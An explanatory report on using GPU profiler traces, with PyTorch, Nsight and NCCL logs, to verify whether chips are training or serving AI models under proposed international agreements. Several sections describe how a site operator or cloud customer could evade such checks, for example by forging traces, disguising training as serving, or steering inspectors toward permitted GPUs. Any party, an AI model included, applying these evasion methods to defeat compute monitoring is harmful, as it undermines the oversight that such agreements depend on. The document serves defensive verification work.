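# Profiler traces as evidence of whether GPUs are training or serving AI models

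## What a profiler trace is and what an inspector hopes to learn from it

A profiler is software that records the work a computer does while a program runs, and a profiler trace is the resulting time-ordered record. In AI, the trace mostly covers GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Companies use GPUs both to train large AI models and to serve them, which means running finished models for users. Engineers collect traces to find out why a job is slow. Several proposals for limiting AI development depend on knowing whether GPUs are training a model or serving one. No treaty uses profiler traces to determine this today, but an accurate trace shows the difference in fine detail.

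The table shows a few simplified trace entries from a training job and a few from a serving job, each run on a single GPU. The start times are illustrative.

| Start (ms) | Training job | Start (ms) | Serving job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | matrix multiplication, first layer, forward | 0 | matrix multiplication, first layer, whole prompt |
| 140 | matrix multiplication, last layer, backward | 60 | matrix multiplication, first layer, one new token |
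| 400 | all-reduce of gradients | 61 | attention, first layer, reads key-value cache |
| 420 | optimizer update of the weights | 72 | matrix multiplication, first layer, one new token |
| 440 | matrix multiplication, first layer, forward | 73 | attention, first layer, reads key-value cache |

The training job repeats a long cycle, while the serving job has one burst of heavy work followed by a run of short, nearly identical steps.

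### Kernels, operations and the two kinds of job

Each entry in the table stands for one or more kernels. A kernel is a program that runs on the GPU, such as one matrix multiplication. The host, the ordinary computer that controls the GPUs, launches kernels from its CPU and also runs the profiler. An operation is a named step in the AI framework, and one operation may launch several kernels.

Hugging Face's *Profiling in PyTorch (Part 1)* (2026), a beginner's guide to the profiler in the AI framework PyTorch, shows what real entries look like. Its example program multiplies two matrices and adds a third. In the resulting trace, the CPU lane contains the operation `aten::matmul`, with a more specific operation, `aten::mm`, nested inside it. The GPU lane contains the kernel that did the multiplication, whose name begins `ampere_bf16_s16816gemm`. That name gives the GPU generation (Ampere),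 the number format (bf16) and the type of calculation (general matrix multiplication). Training and serving can both launch this kernel, so an inspector has to tell them apart by the order of the kernels, their sizes and what surrounds them.

Durations also need careful interpretation, because two genuine traces of the same job will not match to the microsecond. In the same guide, one matrix multiplication on unchanging data usually took about 580 microseconds, but the mean over five steps was 1,084 because the GPU occasionally ran much slower.

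Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Ordinary training has three phases:

- The forward pass runs a batch of examples through the model, layer by layer, and computes its outputs and a loss *L*, a measure of how wrong they are.
- The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and computes the gradient ∂*L*/∂*w* for each weight *w*: how much the loss would change if that weight changed a little.
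- The optimizer step changes the weights. In the simplest version, *w* becomes *w* − η ∂*L*/∂*w*, where η is a small constant. Common optimizers such as Adam also keep running averages of past gradients.

The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training takes about three times as much computation per token (a word or a piece of one) as serving.

Large jobs spread this work over many GPUs. When each GPU holds a copy of the model and processes different examples, each computes different gradients, and the copies would drift apart if each GPU used only its own. To prevent this, the GPUs run a collective, a communication step in which many GPUs take part. The usual one is all-reduce, which sums the gradients across the GPUs and gives every GPU the total.

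Serving does not change the weights, so it needs no backward pass or optimizer step. To answer a request, a language model first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), then generates the answer one token at a time (decode). Each new token requires another pass through all the layers. To avoid recomputing intermediate results for the earlier tokens at each step, the serving software stores them in GPU memory, in a key-value cache that every decode step reads.

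Training and serving differ in the order of their operations, which a short extract from a trace may not reveal. Prefill is a forward pass, so a short extract from it can look much like one from the start of a training step. The presence of collectives doesn't distinguish the two either, because a model too large for one GPU also needs them for serving. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, attribute the difficulty to the fact that both kinds of job consist of basic arithmetic.

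### Why anyone would need to tell them apart

The clearest case is a rule that caps training and permits serving. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with such a rule. The draft measures training runs in FLOP, the total number of additions and multiplications. It would ban new runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs alone. Existing AI services could continue. The company or state body that runs a data center (the site operator) would declare what its chips are doing. Inspectors would check the declaration, for instance with cameras, power measurements, mechanisms on the chips or a rerun of the declared work. If no method gave enough assurance, the site operator would have to power off the chips.

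Because of that last provision, an inspector can do harm either by mistaking training for serving, which lets a forbidden run go ahead, or by failing to confirm honest serving, which shuts down a lawful service.

By the draft's figures, sixteen H100s, a common data-center GPU, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. At the same rate per GPU, a thousand H100s would cross the upper limit of 10^24 in about twelve days. A site operator with tens of thousands of GPUs could therefore commit a violation using only a small fraction of them.

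In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a way to check chips for forbidden training runs. Software built into the chip would occasionally save a copy of the model weights held in the chip's memory, and the developer would keep a transcript of each training run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips and check that the saved weights match a declared transcript, in part by repeating pieces of the training. A profiler trace would serve a similar purpose, but it lists kernels instead of saving weights. This makes it weaker in an important respect, because it can show that a GPU did training-like work but has no weights to tie that work to a particular model.

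A government could also use the distinction at home. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, wanted cloud companies to verify what their largest customers do. Their case study was US Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP until it was rescinded in January 2025. Under their scheme, the customer declares the purpose of a large job, the cloud company runs an automatic classifier on the job's technical readings, and staff follow up if the result is uncertain. Heim and colleagues thought this was likely feasible for large-scale training and serving, but warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high when each false alarm could lead to a report to a regulator.

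An inspector does not have to classify every GPU if the site operator can show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for any forbidden run, an approach Scher and Thiergart call "compute accounting". Traces could help to reduce the number of unverified chip-hours, alongside reruns of declared work and limits on the bandwidth between chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar accounting step in a scheme with six largely independent layers, from security features in chips to whistleblower programs. One of the research problems it lists is very close to trace reading: how to establish what code a job ran, even if someone has tried to obscure it, given trustworthy system software with access to the kernels and the memory.

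*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight schemes for international AI agreements and found that seven include on-site inspectors and four include on-chip verification mechanisms. A rack of GPUs looks the same whether it is training or serving, so an inspector in a data center needs other evidence to tell the two apart.

Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, listed classifying jobs as training, serving or non-AI work as an unsolved problem. They singled out the difficulty of protecting customers' privacy and of classifying jobs that customers deliberately disguise. Researchers have since made progress, mostly with coarser signals than traces. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, using readings such as power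 and memory use taken once a second. Detection fell to between 43% and 87% against unfamiliar disguises built with inside knowledge of the classifier. Other groups avoid relying on the site operator's software by measuring the electric current that the GPU draws. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used this method to sort training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, checked current against declared work and flagged at least 99.9% of recording windows that contained forbidden training, including training under five disguises.

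Telling training from serving looks close to solved on the hardware and models in these experiments when nobody disguises the job. Classifying disguised jobs is harder. A classifier returns a probability of training, and a trace could add an explanation by showing the backward pass and the optimizer step.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and serving may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation, as models gain more of their ability from computation at serving time and the two kinds of job grow more alike. If that happens, even an inspector who could always tell training from serving in a trace would be enforcing a rule that draws the line in the wrong place.

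### A cloud customer and a site operator can cheat in different ways

A trace's value as evidence depends on who might want to deceive the inspector. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish two adversaries. One is a cloud customer that rents GPUs and controls only its own software. The other owns or runs the hardware and controls everything on the host, including the operating system and the drivers (the software the host uses to control the GPUs).

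If the cloud company runs the profiler from its own side of the machine, the customer cannot easily change the record. To hide training, the customer has to change what the GPU does, for example by slowing training down, mixing it with serving or splitting it among several cloud companies. These disguises make training less efficient, and Heim and colleagues suggest that on a training run worth tens of millions of dollars the loss might make many of them too expensive.

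A site operator could more easily train on the GPU and hand over a trace of something else. The profiler is software on a computer that the operator controls, so an ordinary trace can't rule this out. Rahman and Tajdari state that their results hold against a site operator only if the hardware prevents the operator from altering the readings or feeding in false ones. Profiler traces would need at least the same protection.

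In practice, the two adversaries are harder to separate. Some customers rent "bare metal" machines, where, as Heim and colleagues explain, the customer is responsible for all the software. Such a customer has much of a site operator's power over the host. The choice of profiler also matters. The profiler in the Hugging Face example runs inside the program it records, so if a cloud company simply asks its customer for that kind of trace, the customer produces the evidence. Many leading AI developers also run their own data centers or have close partnerships with the companies that do. Heim and colleagues note that a developer and a cloud provider that are essentially the same entity have a reason to collude, in which case the inspector must again guard against a dishonest site operator.

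For an international agreement, the site operator is the adversary to plan for. Scher and Thiergart assume this is a well-resourced state, which can accept losses that would deter a company. On that assumption, they consider many simple readings easy to fake, for example by training 20% slower so that the job resembles serving. Shavit assumes the inspected party is a "covert adversary", which will break the rule only if it can still appear to comply, and open refusal of inspection is then a matter for diplomacy.

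### What a trace has to answer

An inspector with a folder of traces has three separate questions to settle:

- Is this trace training?
- Is this trace true?
- Do the sampled traces represent the whole fleet?

To tell whether a trace shows training, an inspector needs to understand kernels, the usual order of a training step, and the kinds of jobs that make traces hard to interpret. Even if the trace does show training, the run may not be a violation, because the draft treaty allows small training runs without approval and medium ones with it. The inspector therefore also has to know how many GPUs took part and for how long.

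An inspector who can read a trace well can still be misled if the trace is false. A site operator could supply a flawless record of serving that it made on another GPU or on another day. To detect this, the inspector has to compare the trace with other evidence, preferably evidence the operator cannot alter. This is less of a concern when the inspector is checking a cloud customer, provided that the cloud company is honest and recorded the trace itself.

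Even an accurate, correctly interpreted trace of one GPU for one minute does not show what the other GPUs did, or what that GPU did an hour later. To address this, Shavit proposed that inspectors choose chips at random. The inspectors must make the choice themselves, because a site operator that knows which GPUs they will examine, and when, can keep those GPUs on permitted work.

An inspector needs good answers to all three questions to conclude that no large training run took place, which is the conclusion inspectors would usually have to reach under an agreement. But a single true trace of an undeclared training step is enough to contradict a declaration of serving, however small the sample.

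Even then it covers only the GPUs that the inspector knows about, either because someone declared them or because they were found. Baker and colleagues treat hidden data centers as a separate part of the verification problem. Koopmanschap and Barten do too, and they expect it to become the hardest part as the computation needed for a violation shrinks. They cite a catalog by the research group Epoch AI, which looked only for large and visible sites and located facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips.

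## Choosing a profiling tool and getting a usable trace

The choice of profiling tool and settings determines whether an inspector sees a backward pass in the trace as a named operation, as a series of unexplained kernels, or not at all. Most tools for NVIDIA GPUs are built on the same software layers, and following one operation through those layers shows where each part of a trace comes from.

### From a Python call to a trace file

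In the Hugging Face example, which ran on an NVIDIA A100 GPU, the Python call `torch.matmul` leads to a kernel in four steps:

1. PyTorch receives the call as `aten::matmul`, which passes two plain matrices to `aten::mm`. It would pass a batch of matrices to `aten::bmm`.
2. `aten::mm` calls cuBLAS, NVIDIA's linear algebra library, which contains hundreds of kernel variants. To help choose one, cuBLAS queries CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, about how much of the kernel's work would fit on one of the GPU's processors at a time.
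3. cuBLAS calls the CUDA function `cudaLaunchKernel`, which puts the kernel in a queue. The CPU moves on without waiting for the result.
4. The GPU runs the kernel when it reaches the front of the queue.

PyTorch records the two operations. CUPTI (the CUDA Profiling Tools Interface), NVIDIA's library for building profilers, records the launch and the kernel. Kineto, a library inside the PyTorch profiler, collects both sets of records and puts them on one timeline. PyTorch's *Profiling to understand torch.compile performance* (2023) lists three records to expect for an operation that launches one kernel: a CPU event, a launch and a GPU event.

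Two identifiers link these records. CUDA gives every call a unique correlation ID, according to an answer on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What does correlationId mean?*, and the kernel's record has the same ID as the call that launched it. Kineto links the launch to the operation by passing CUPTI a second number, an external correlation ID, when the operation begins. This ID applies only to the calling thread, according to NVIDIA's *CUPTI Activity API*. A thread is one of the sequences of instructions that a program runs side by side on the CPU. Trace viewers draw the links as arrows, so an inspector can click on a kernel and follow it back to the operation that launched it. Without the links, the inspector would have only the kernel's name, which can be the same in training and serving.

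Kineto writes the trace as JSON, a plain text format, which free viewers such as Perfetto display with the CPU's events above the GPU's. Nsight Systems, NVIDIA's own tracing tool, writes a binary file ending in `.nsys-rep` and can export it to an SQLite database, which lets an inspector search a long trace with queries. PyTorch warns that JSON traces over 1 GB can be difficult to open in the Chrome browser's viewer, while NVIDIA's *Get Started With Nsight Systems* says the tool's viewer can show more than 10 million events on a laptop. JSON is also easy to edit, so it offers no protection against forgery.

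The PyTorch profiler can also print a summary table of the total time for each operation, but the table omits the order of events, so it is of little use to an inspector.

### What each tool records and misses

NVIDIA distinguishes tracing from profiling. Tracing records the times of kernels, launches and memory copies while a program runs. Profiling, in this narrower sense, measures kernels with hardware counters and may run a kernel or the whole program several times to get all the measurements. An inspector who wants to know what kind of job is running mostly needs tracing.

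The table compares the main options. NCCL is NVIDIA's library for collectives. NVML and DCGM are NVIDIA's interfaces for polled telemetry. A CUDA graph is a prepared sequence of kernels that a program launches with one call. XProf is the profiler for TPUs, Google's AI chips.

| Tool | What it records | Slowdown | Permissions | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PyTorch profiler | Operations, launches and kernels; input shapes and source lines on request | Grows with the detail requested | Those of the program it runs in | Other programs on the same GPU |
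| Nsight Systems | Launches, kernels, memory copies and CPU threads; PyTorch operations on request | Significant with some options | Ordinary user on Linux | Programs already running; other users' programs; by default, the kernels inside CUDA graphs |
| Nsight Compute | Hardware counters for individual kernels | High, because it may rerun kernels | Administrator, or access that an administrator enables | The job's normal timing |
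| NCCL debug log | Type, size, data type and GPU group of each collective | The cost of writing a text log | Control of the job's settings at launch | Computation, and when each collective ran |
| NCCL profiler plugin (ncclsee) | Totals by type and size of collective | Light | Control of the job's settings at launch | Computation and individual collectives |
| NVML, DCGM | Power, temperature, memory use and similar readings | Negligible | Ordinary user for basic readings | Individual kernels |
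| PyTorch profiler on AMD GPUs | Operations, launches and kernels | Grows with the detail requested | Those of the program it runs in | Other programs on the same GPU |
| XProf on TPUs | Operations of the compiled program | Grows with the detail requested | Those of the program it runs in | Operations that the compiler merged |

For a PyTorch job, the PyTorch profiler is usually the best tool to start with, because its operation names make the kernels much easier to interpret. It can begin recording in the middle of a run, but only if someone prepared the program for it. Nsight Systems doesn't require changes to the program, so it works for jobs written in other frameworks.

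Neither tool lets an inspector record everything running on a GPU that is already in use. Nsight Systems has a system-wide setting, but NVIDIA's *User Guide* says that even this traces only CUDA programs that the same user launched after collection began. A job started earlier or from another account could use the same GPU without appearing in the trace. An agreement that relies on traces would therefore have to require a profiler to be in place before each job starts, and the inspector would also need a list of every process on the GPU.

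According to the guide, if Nsight Systems launches a program and records it for a fixed time, it terminates the program by default when the time is up. An inspector who asks for a 30-second sample without changing this setting could shut down a customer's service.

#### Slowdown

NVIDIA describes the overhead of CUPTI-based tools as low, but warns in its Nsight Systems guide of "significant runtime overhead" for several options, including tracking GPU memory use, recording which code made each CUDA call, and tracing the individual kernels inside CUDA graphs. The overhead depends on the job and is proportionally largest for small kernels, because the profiler does a roughly fixed amount of work for each kernel. The inspector can measure it most simply by timing the same job with the profiler on and off, which also indicates how far the trace departs from normal running.

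NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs can reduce this overhead by timing kernels in hardware. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for CUPTI describe the resulting times as more accurate than those from the older software method, and the expected overhead as minimal. The feature didn't work on GPUs split between several users or in confidential computing mode, which encrypts a job's data, when NVIDIA introduced it in CUDA 12.8. NVIDIA expected to lift these limits, so an inspector should check which CUDA version is in use.

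#### Permissions

An ordinary Linux user can run Nsight Systems, but hardware counters and the Blackwell timing feature need more rights. NVIDIA restricted the counters to administrators by default after researchers showed in 2018 that one program could use them to spy on another. Since driver version R610, an administrator can grant a user three separate rights: counters for the user's own program, counters for the whole GPU, and hardware tracing for the whole GPU. An inspector could therefore have a tracing account without full control of the machine. But the site operator, as administrator, decides whether to grant these rights, so the agreement must require it to grant them.

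#### Collectives

The NCCL debug log records how much data each collective, such as an all-reduce, moved and between which GPUs. A basic kernel trace often omits these details, though it does show that the collective ran and for how long. The only timing in the log is when the CPU queued each collective.

*Understanding LLM Communication* (Borzyk, 2026) combined such logs with Nsight Systems traces from training runs on four GPUs. The two records did not always match one to one. In one run, a GPU's log listed 8,682 all-gathers (a collective in which every GPU receives the pieces held by the others), twice the 4,341 in its trace. Borzyk could not establish the cause of the doubled entries, and the counts for the other three GPUs agreed exactly. In another run, each GPU logged 320 sends and 320 receives, but the trace showed 330 kernels that did both at once.

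To match the records anyway, Borzyk used an algorithm that biologists use to compare DNA. It aligns the two sequences of collectives, allowing gaps in either. In the basic scoring, a match earns 5 points, a gap loses 5 and a mismatch loses 15, so two gaps are penalized less than one false match. On artificial records with 20% of the entries missing from both sides, the method reached an F1 score (a combined measure of how many of its matches are right and how many of the true matches it finds) of 0.81, against 0.26 for a simpler method. An inspector can therefore use the log to check a trace, but should compare the order of the collectives and not expect equal totals.

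Newer software makes this matching less necessary. NCCL annotates its collectives with details such as message size, and CUPTI has been able to decode these annotations since CUDA 13.0. Borzyk describes another option, a plugin called ncclsee that combines NCCL's own profiling interface with CUPTI's kernel times. It needs CUPTI because NCCL's "stop" event means only that the CPU has queued a collective, which may not have finished or even started.

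#### Telemetry and other chips

Polled telemetry is much coarser than a trace. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier used it, but an inspector cannot point to a backward pass in a list of power readings. Nsight Systems can now collect DCGM readings alongside a trace and show both on one timeline.

The PyTorch profiler also works on AMD GPUs, using AMD's launch functions. AMD's *PyTorch traces in TraceLens* shows the same chain of operation, launch and kernel, joined by the same kind of arrows. Makers of other chips can connect to Kineto through a plugin. According to PyTorch, Kineto handles the correlation IDs and the vendor supplies the kernel events, so the inspector also has to trust the vendor's code. XProf traces of TPUs take different skills to read, because Google's compiler rewrites the whole program before it runs.

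### Settings that matter to an inspector

#### Input shapes

The PyTorch profiler records the dimensions of each operation's inputs when `record_shapes=True` is set, and an inspector can use them to calculate how much arithmetic the operation did. Multiplying an *m* × *k* matrix by a *k* × *n* matrix takes about 2*mkn* additions and multiplications. In the Hugging Face example, all three dimensions were 4,096, which gives 137 billion. The kernel usually took 580 microseconds, so the GPU was doing about 237 trillion calculations per second. An A100's peak for 16-bit numbers is 312 trillion, so the record is plausible. If a trace showed the same multiplication finishing in 200 microseconds, the implied speed would be more than twice the chip's peak, so the recorded shape or time would have to be wrong.

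Tensor shapes can also be used to estimate a training run's total FLOP, which can then be compared with an agreement's limits. The estimate is the FLOP summed over all operations in one training step, multiplied by the number of steps and GPUs. Nsight Systems gained a similar option to record shapes for PyTorch jobs in 2026, which NVIDIA offers separately because it adds overhead.

#### Call stacks and CPU events

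Another setting, `with_stack`, records the file and line number of the code behind each operation. A line in a file named `optimizer.py` would be a strong hint of training, but the operator chooses the file names. The setting also reveals details of the operator's source code. A third setting, `with_modules`, is meant to record the name of the model component behind each operation, but according to PyTorch's *Source code for torch.autograd.profiler*, it works only for models in an older format called TorchScript.

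Turning off CPU events lowers the overhead. It also removes the operations' names, so an inspector should usually refuse it.

#### How much to capture

Engineers rarely record more than a few steps. The Hugging Face script skips one step, runs the profiler for another without keeping the data, and records the next three. The first recorded step still contained some one-off setup work, which left a gap of 228 microseconds before the multiplication, compared with about 5 in the next two steps. Running the program for a while before recording removed the difference.

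It is better for an inspector to set a minimum duration for a trace than to ask for a number of steps. The program being profiled marks where each step ends, so it could count one layer or one token as a step. Some training jobs also run several forward and backward passes before each optimizer step, so a short capture might not contain an optimizer step at all. The minimum duration should be long enough to include several repeats of the job's longest cycle.

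#### One GPU or all of them

In a typical large job, each GPU has its own process, and the PyTorch profiler writes a separate trace for each process. One trace may be enough to recognize training when every GPU does the same work on different data. But when each GPU runs different layers of the model, a single trace covers only part of the model and cannot establish how many GPUs took part.

Holistic Trace Analysis, a free PyTorch library that Meta developed for its own training jobs, reads the traces of all GPUs in a job together. It divides each GPU's time into computation, communication, memory operations and idle time. It counts communication that overlaps with computation as computation, so the breakdown understates how long the GPUs spent exchanging data.

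An inspector can use the NCCL log to check whether any traces are missing. The log records the size of each group of GPUs that a job sets up for collectives. If it lists a group of 64 GPUs and the site operator has supplied eight traces, the inspector knows that 56 traces are missing.

### Errors in honest traces

Several kinds of error are common enough for inspectors to learn in advance. Inspectors who know them are less likely to mistake an error for cheating and accuse an honest site operator, or to excuse every oddity and be easily fooled.

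#### Labels that miss the backward pass

Programmers can add their own labels to a trace, and many label the forward pass, backward pass and optimizer step. The "backward" label is often misleading because PyTorch runs GPU backward passes on a different CPU thread from the one that started the label. The profiler therefore may not assign the backward kernels to the label, so a backward pass that took over a second can be listed with less than a millisecond of GPU time.

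The kernels are still in the trace, under operations with names such as `AddmmBackward0`. An inspector should search for these names and for the links that PyTorch's profiler draws between forward and backward operations, and treat the programmer's labels as hints. Nsight Systems 2026.6.1 added its own way to link backward calls to their GPU work across threads.

#### Missing records

CUPTI stores records in memory buffers until the profiler collects them, and drops records if it runs out of space. It counts the dropped records, and the inspector can ask for this count. Kernels can also be missing from the end of a capture. In the Hugging Face example, the profiler makes the CPU wait for the GPU to finish before closing the trace. Without this wait, the trace would lack kernel times.

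Profilers also omit some records by design. By default, Nsight Systems records a CUDA graph as a single item, which could hide thousands of kernels. Some kernels written in Triton, a language for GPU programs, have a launch and a GPU event but no CPU event, so they appear without a named operation.

#### Gaps that the profiler causes

Hugging Face found an unexplained pause between two kernels and suspected that the profiler had stopped to request more buffer memory. To test this, it recorded 20 steps instead of three. The pause appeared only once, near the start, which we would expect from a buffer request but not from a regular feature of the job. An inspector can test other suspicious gaps the same way.

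#### Wrong records

Profilers have bugs. NVIDIA has fixed faults in CUPTI that produced kernel times of zero, kept outdated details after a program changed a CUDA graph, and collected counter samples from the wrong GPU in a machine with several. CUDA 13.5 fixed another, which listed a memory-fill operation as a kernel. The inspector therefore needs the exact versions of the profiler, CUDA and the driver to check whether an anomaly is a known bug and, if it is, to ask the site operator to repeat the capture with a corrected version.

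#### Clocks that disagree

A trace combines timestamps from the CPU and GPU clocks, so CUPTI has to convert one to the other. An error in the conversion can create false gaps or make kernels appear to overlap. NVIDIA found such a problem with CUDA 12.3 on its Tegra chips, which are not data-center GPUs.

Clocks on different machines can be much further apart. Borzyk corrects for this using collectives, because all the GPUs in an all-reduce take part at about the same time. The method compares each GPU's start time in each collective with the median across GPUs, then takes the GPU's median difference over many collectives as its clock error. On artificial traces with errors of up to 50 milliseconds, it recovered the true errors to within 200 nanoseconds. It assumes that the error stays constant, so it suits short captures better than long ones. Nsight Systems now also has a feature for aligning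 traces from several machines. The inspector should keep the original times whichever method it uses, because the correction may be wrong.

### A minimum specification

A trace worth judging should meet these requirements:

- **The original trace file.** A summary table loses the order of events.
- **Operations, launches and kernels, with their correlation IDs.** The inspector needs all three to explain what a kernel was for.
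- **Input shapes and number formats.** These allow the inspector to estimate the computation and to spot impossible speeds.
- **A start time and duration that the inspector chooses.** The capture should begin after warm-up and include several repeats of the job's longest cycle, or a short extract may miss the optimizer step.
- **Traces from every GPU in the job over the same period.** One GPU may run only part of the model. If this is too much data, the site operator should at least supply the full list of GPUs, and the inspector should choose which to trace.
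- **The individual kernels inside CUDA graphs, for at least part of the capture.** A whole graph recorded as one item does not reveal what it computed.
- **A list of all processes on each GPU.** Otherwise another program could be training outside the trace.
- **NCCL logs for the same run, from its start.** They give the size of each group of GPUs and the amount of data in each collective.
- **The number of dropped records.** Without it, the inspector cannot tell a quiet GPU from an overfilled buffer.
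- **The profiler's settings and all software versions.** Many honest omissions and errors depend on them.
- **Original times from every machine, with any clock corrections listed separately.** The inspector can then repeat the alignment.
- **The job's speed with the profiler off.** A large difference means that the trace is a poor guide to how the job normally runs.

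## How to recognize a training step in a trace

A trace that meets these requirements can be very long. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report on training DeepSeek's V4 models on Huawei's Ascend chips, describes one with 206,503 compute kernel launches and about 40 seconds of computation. An inspector can't read a trace that long line by line, so they have to know what to search for.

The best sign of a training step is the matrix multiplication that computes the gradient of a weight matrix. Ordinary serving never requires it, and it makes up between a quarter and a third of the matrix arithmetic in ordinary training. An inspector can recognize it by its dimensions, even if names are missing from the trace. Attention, gradient exchange and the optimizer step leave further signs of training.

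In *TraceLens*, Jassani, Weisz and colleagues (2026) used AMD's tool for summarizing traces to analyze a trace of a Llama model in training. The dimensions in the trace match the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which has 80 layers, and the counts fit two training steps of about 28 seconds each.

### The forward pass looks much like serving

Each layer of a typical language model contains an attention step, which combines information across tokens, and several linear layers, which each multiply their input by a weight matrix. In the Llama trace these appear as `flash_attn::_flash_attn_forward` and `aten::mm`, names that are just as common in serving.

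The end of the forward pass is more informative. Training computes a loss from predictions at every position in the text, so the model's last linear layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, processes the whole batch. A loss operation such as `aten::nll_loss_forward` follows. When answering a prompt, a model needs scores only at the prompt's last token, and serving software usually skips the rest. But software that grades existing text, for example to evaluate a model, also computes scores and a loss for every token, so this pattern only suggests training.

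Training also has to keep the input of each linear layer until the backward pass uses it. If the profiler recorded memory use, the inspector should see it rise during the forward pass and fall during the backward pass. NVIDIA's *Performance Considerations* gives the example of a linear layer with a 1,024 by 1,024 weight matrix in the 8-bit number format FP8. After a forward pass, the layer took up 6 MB in training and 3 MB in serving, because training also stored a more precise copy of the weights and a copy of the input.

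### The backward pass adds two multiplications to every one

A linear layer computes *Y* = *XW*, where *X* has one row for each token and *W* is the weight matrix. For token *t* and output feature *j*,

*Y*<sub>tj</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> *X*<sub>ti</sub> *W*<sub>ij</sub>

When the backward pass reaches this layer, it has already computed *dY*, the gradient of the loss with respect to each entry of *Y*. It must still compute two more gradients.

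The optimizer needs the gradient of the weights. Each weight *W*<sub>ij</sub> affects the loss through every token in the batch, so the chain rule adds up the contributions of all the tokens:

*dW*<sub>ij</sub> = Σ<sub>t</sub> *X*<sub>ti</sub> *dY*<sub>tj</sub>, or *dW* = *X*ᵀ*dY*

The layer before this one needs the gradient of its own output, which is *X*:

*dX*<sub>ti</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> *dY*<sub>tj</sub> *W*<sub>ij</sub>, or *dX* = *dY* *W*ᵀ

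The table works this out for 4,096 tokens and a weight matrix of 8,192 by 28,672.

| Multiplication | Inputs | Output | Sums over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward, *XW* | 4,096 × 8,192 and 8,192 × 28,672 | 4,096 × 28,672 | 8,192 input features |
| Input gradient, *dY* *W*ᵀ | 4,096 × 28,672 and 28,672 × 8,192 | 4,096 × 8,192 | 28,672 output features |
| Weight gradient, *X*ᵀ*dY* | 8,192 × 4,096 and 4,096 × 28,672 | 8,192 × 28,672 | 4,096 tokens |

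The same three numbers appear in every row, so each multiplication takes 2 × 4,096 × 8,192 × 28,672, or about 1.92 trillion, floating-point operations. For this layer, training takes 5.77 trillion operations, while serving the same tokens takes 1.92 trillion.

The times are also nearly equal, at least in 16-bit formats. NVIDIA's *GEMM Profiling Tutorial* timed all the linear layers in one layer of a 5-billion-parameter model on an H200 GPU. The forward multiplications took 10.7 milliseconds, the input gradients 10.8 and the weight gradients 10.5. With 8-bit and 4-bit formats on a newer B300, the input gradients were 5–13% slower than the forward pass, and individual multiplications differed by more. An inspector should therefore compare the amount of arithmetic, calculated from the recorded shapes, before the durations.

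#### Why the weight gradient is the strongest sign

When a model serves users, the result of multiplying by a weight matrix always has one row per token. A training step also computes weight gradients. This multiplication sums over the tokens, so its output has the shape of the weights however many tokens there were. NVIDIA's *Linear/Fully-Connected Layers User's Guide* likewise shows the batch size as the dimension summed over only in the weight gradient. If the inspector has two captures with different numbers of tokens, the forward outputs should differ in size between them, while the weight gradients should stay the same size.

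The input gradient is much weaker evidence of training, because it looks like a forward multiplication through a layer with the dimensions swapped. In Llama, two weight matrices expand 8,192 features to 28,672 and a third shrinks them back, so the input gradient of either of the first two has the same shape as the forward pass of the third.

Some shapes are ambiguous. If 8,192 tokens pass through an 8,192 by 8,192 weight matrix, all three multiplications have identical dimensions. The inspector should then look at a layer with different dimensions or ask for a capture with a different number of tokens. Standard attention also sums over tokens during serving, but its output still has a row for each token. Some alternatives build a small matrix by summing over tokens, so the inspector should check that the output has the same shape as one of the model's large weight matrices, rather than treat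 any sum over tokens as evidence of training.

#### Recomputation raises three to about four

Saved inputs take up a lot of memory, so many training jobs discard some of them and rerun parts of the forward pass when the backward pass needs them. With full recomputation, each weight matrix appears in about four multiplications: the forward pass, its rerun, the input gradient and the weight gradient.

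Jassani and colleagues' trace shows this clearly. For the two matrices that expand 8,192 features to 28,672, the counts fit the following reading:

| Multiplication | Count | Mean time (ms) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forward, including recomputation | 640 | 22.3 |
| Input gradient | 320 | 19.0 |
| Weight gradient | 320 | 19.7 |

Two matrices in each of 80 layers, over two training steps, give a count of 320. The forward count is double that, 640, because recomputation runs each forward operation a second time. Attention has the same two-to-one ratio, with 320 forward operations and 160 backward ones.

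The trace's total of 3,046 matrix multiplications supports this reading. It equals 19 per layer per step, plus 3 per step for the final vocabulary layer. A forward pass through one Llama layer needs five multiplications if the software combines the three that prepare the attention inputs. Training adds ten to compute the gradients and four to recompute forward results, which brings the total to 19 per layer. The last of the five forward multiplications isn't recomputed because no gradient depends on its output. A training step therefore has 3.8 times as many multiplications per layer as a serving pass, slightly below four.

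Recomputation also affects how long a capture has to be. If the first forward pass takes about a quarter of each 28-second step, a capture that fell entirely within those seven seconds would contain no backward pass.

### Other signs of the backward pass

If the names in a trace are intact, the backward pass is easy to find by searching for operation names such as `AddmmBackward0`. AMD gives `pt_autograd_0` as a typical name for the CPU thread that runs these operations. The Llama trace contains `flash_attn::_flash_attn_backward`. For Amazon's AI chips, one AWS reference kernel for the attention backward pass is `nki_samples.reference.attention.flash_attn_bwd`.

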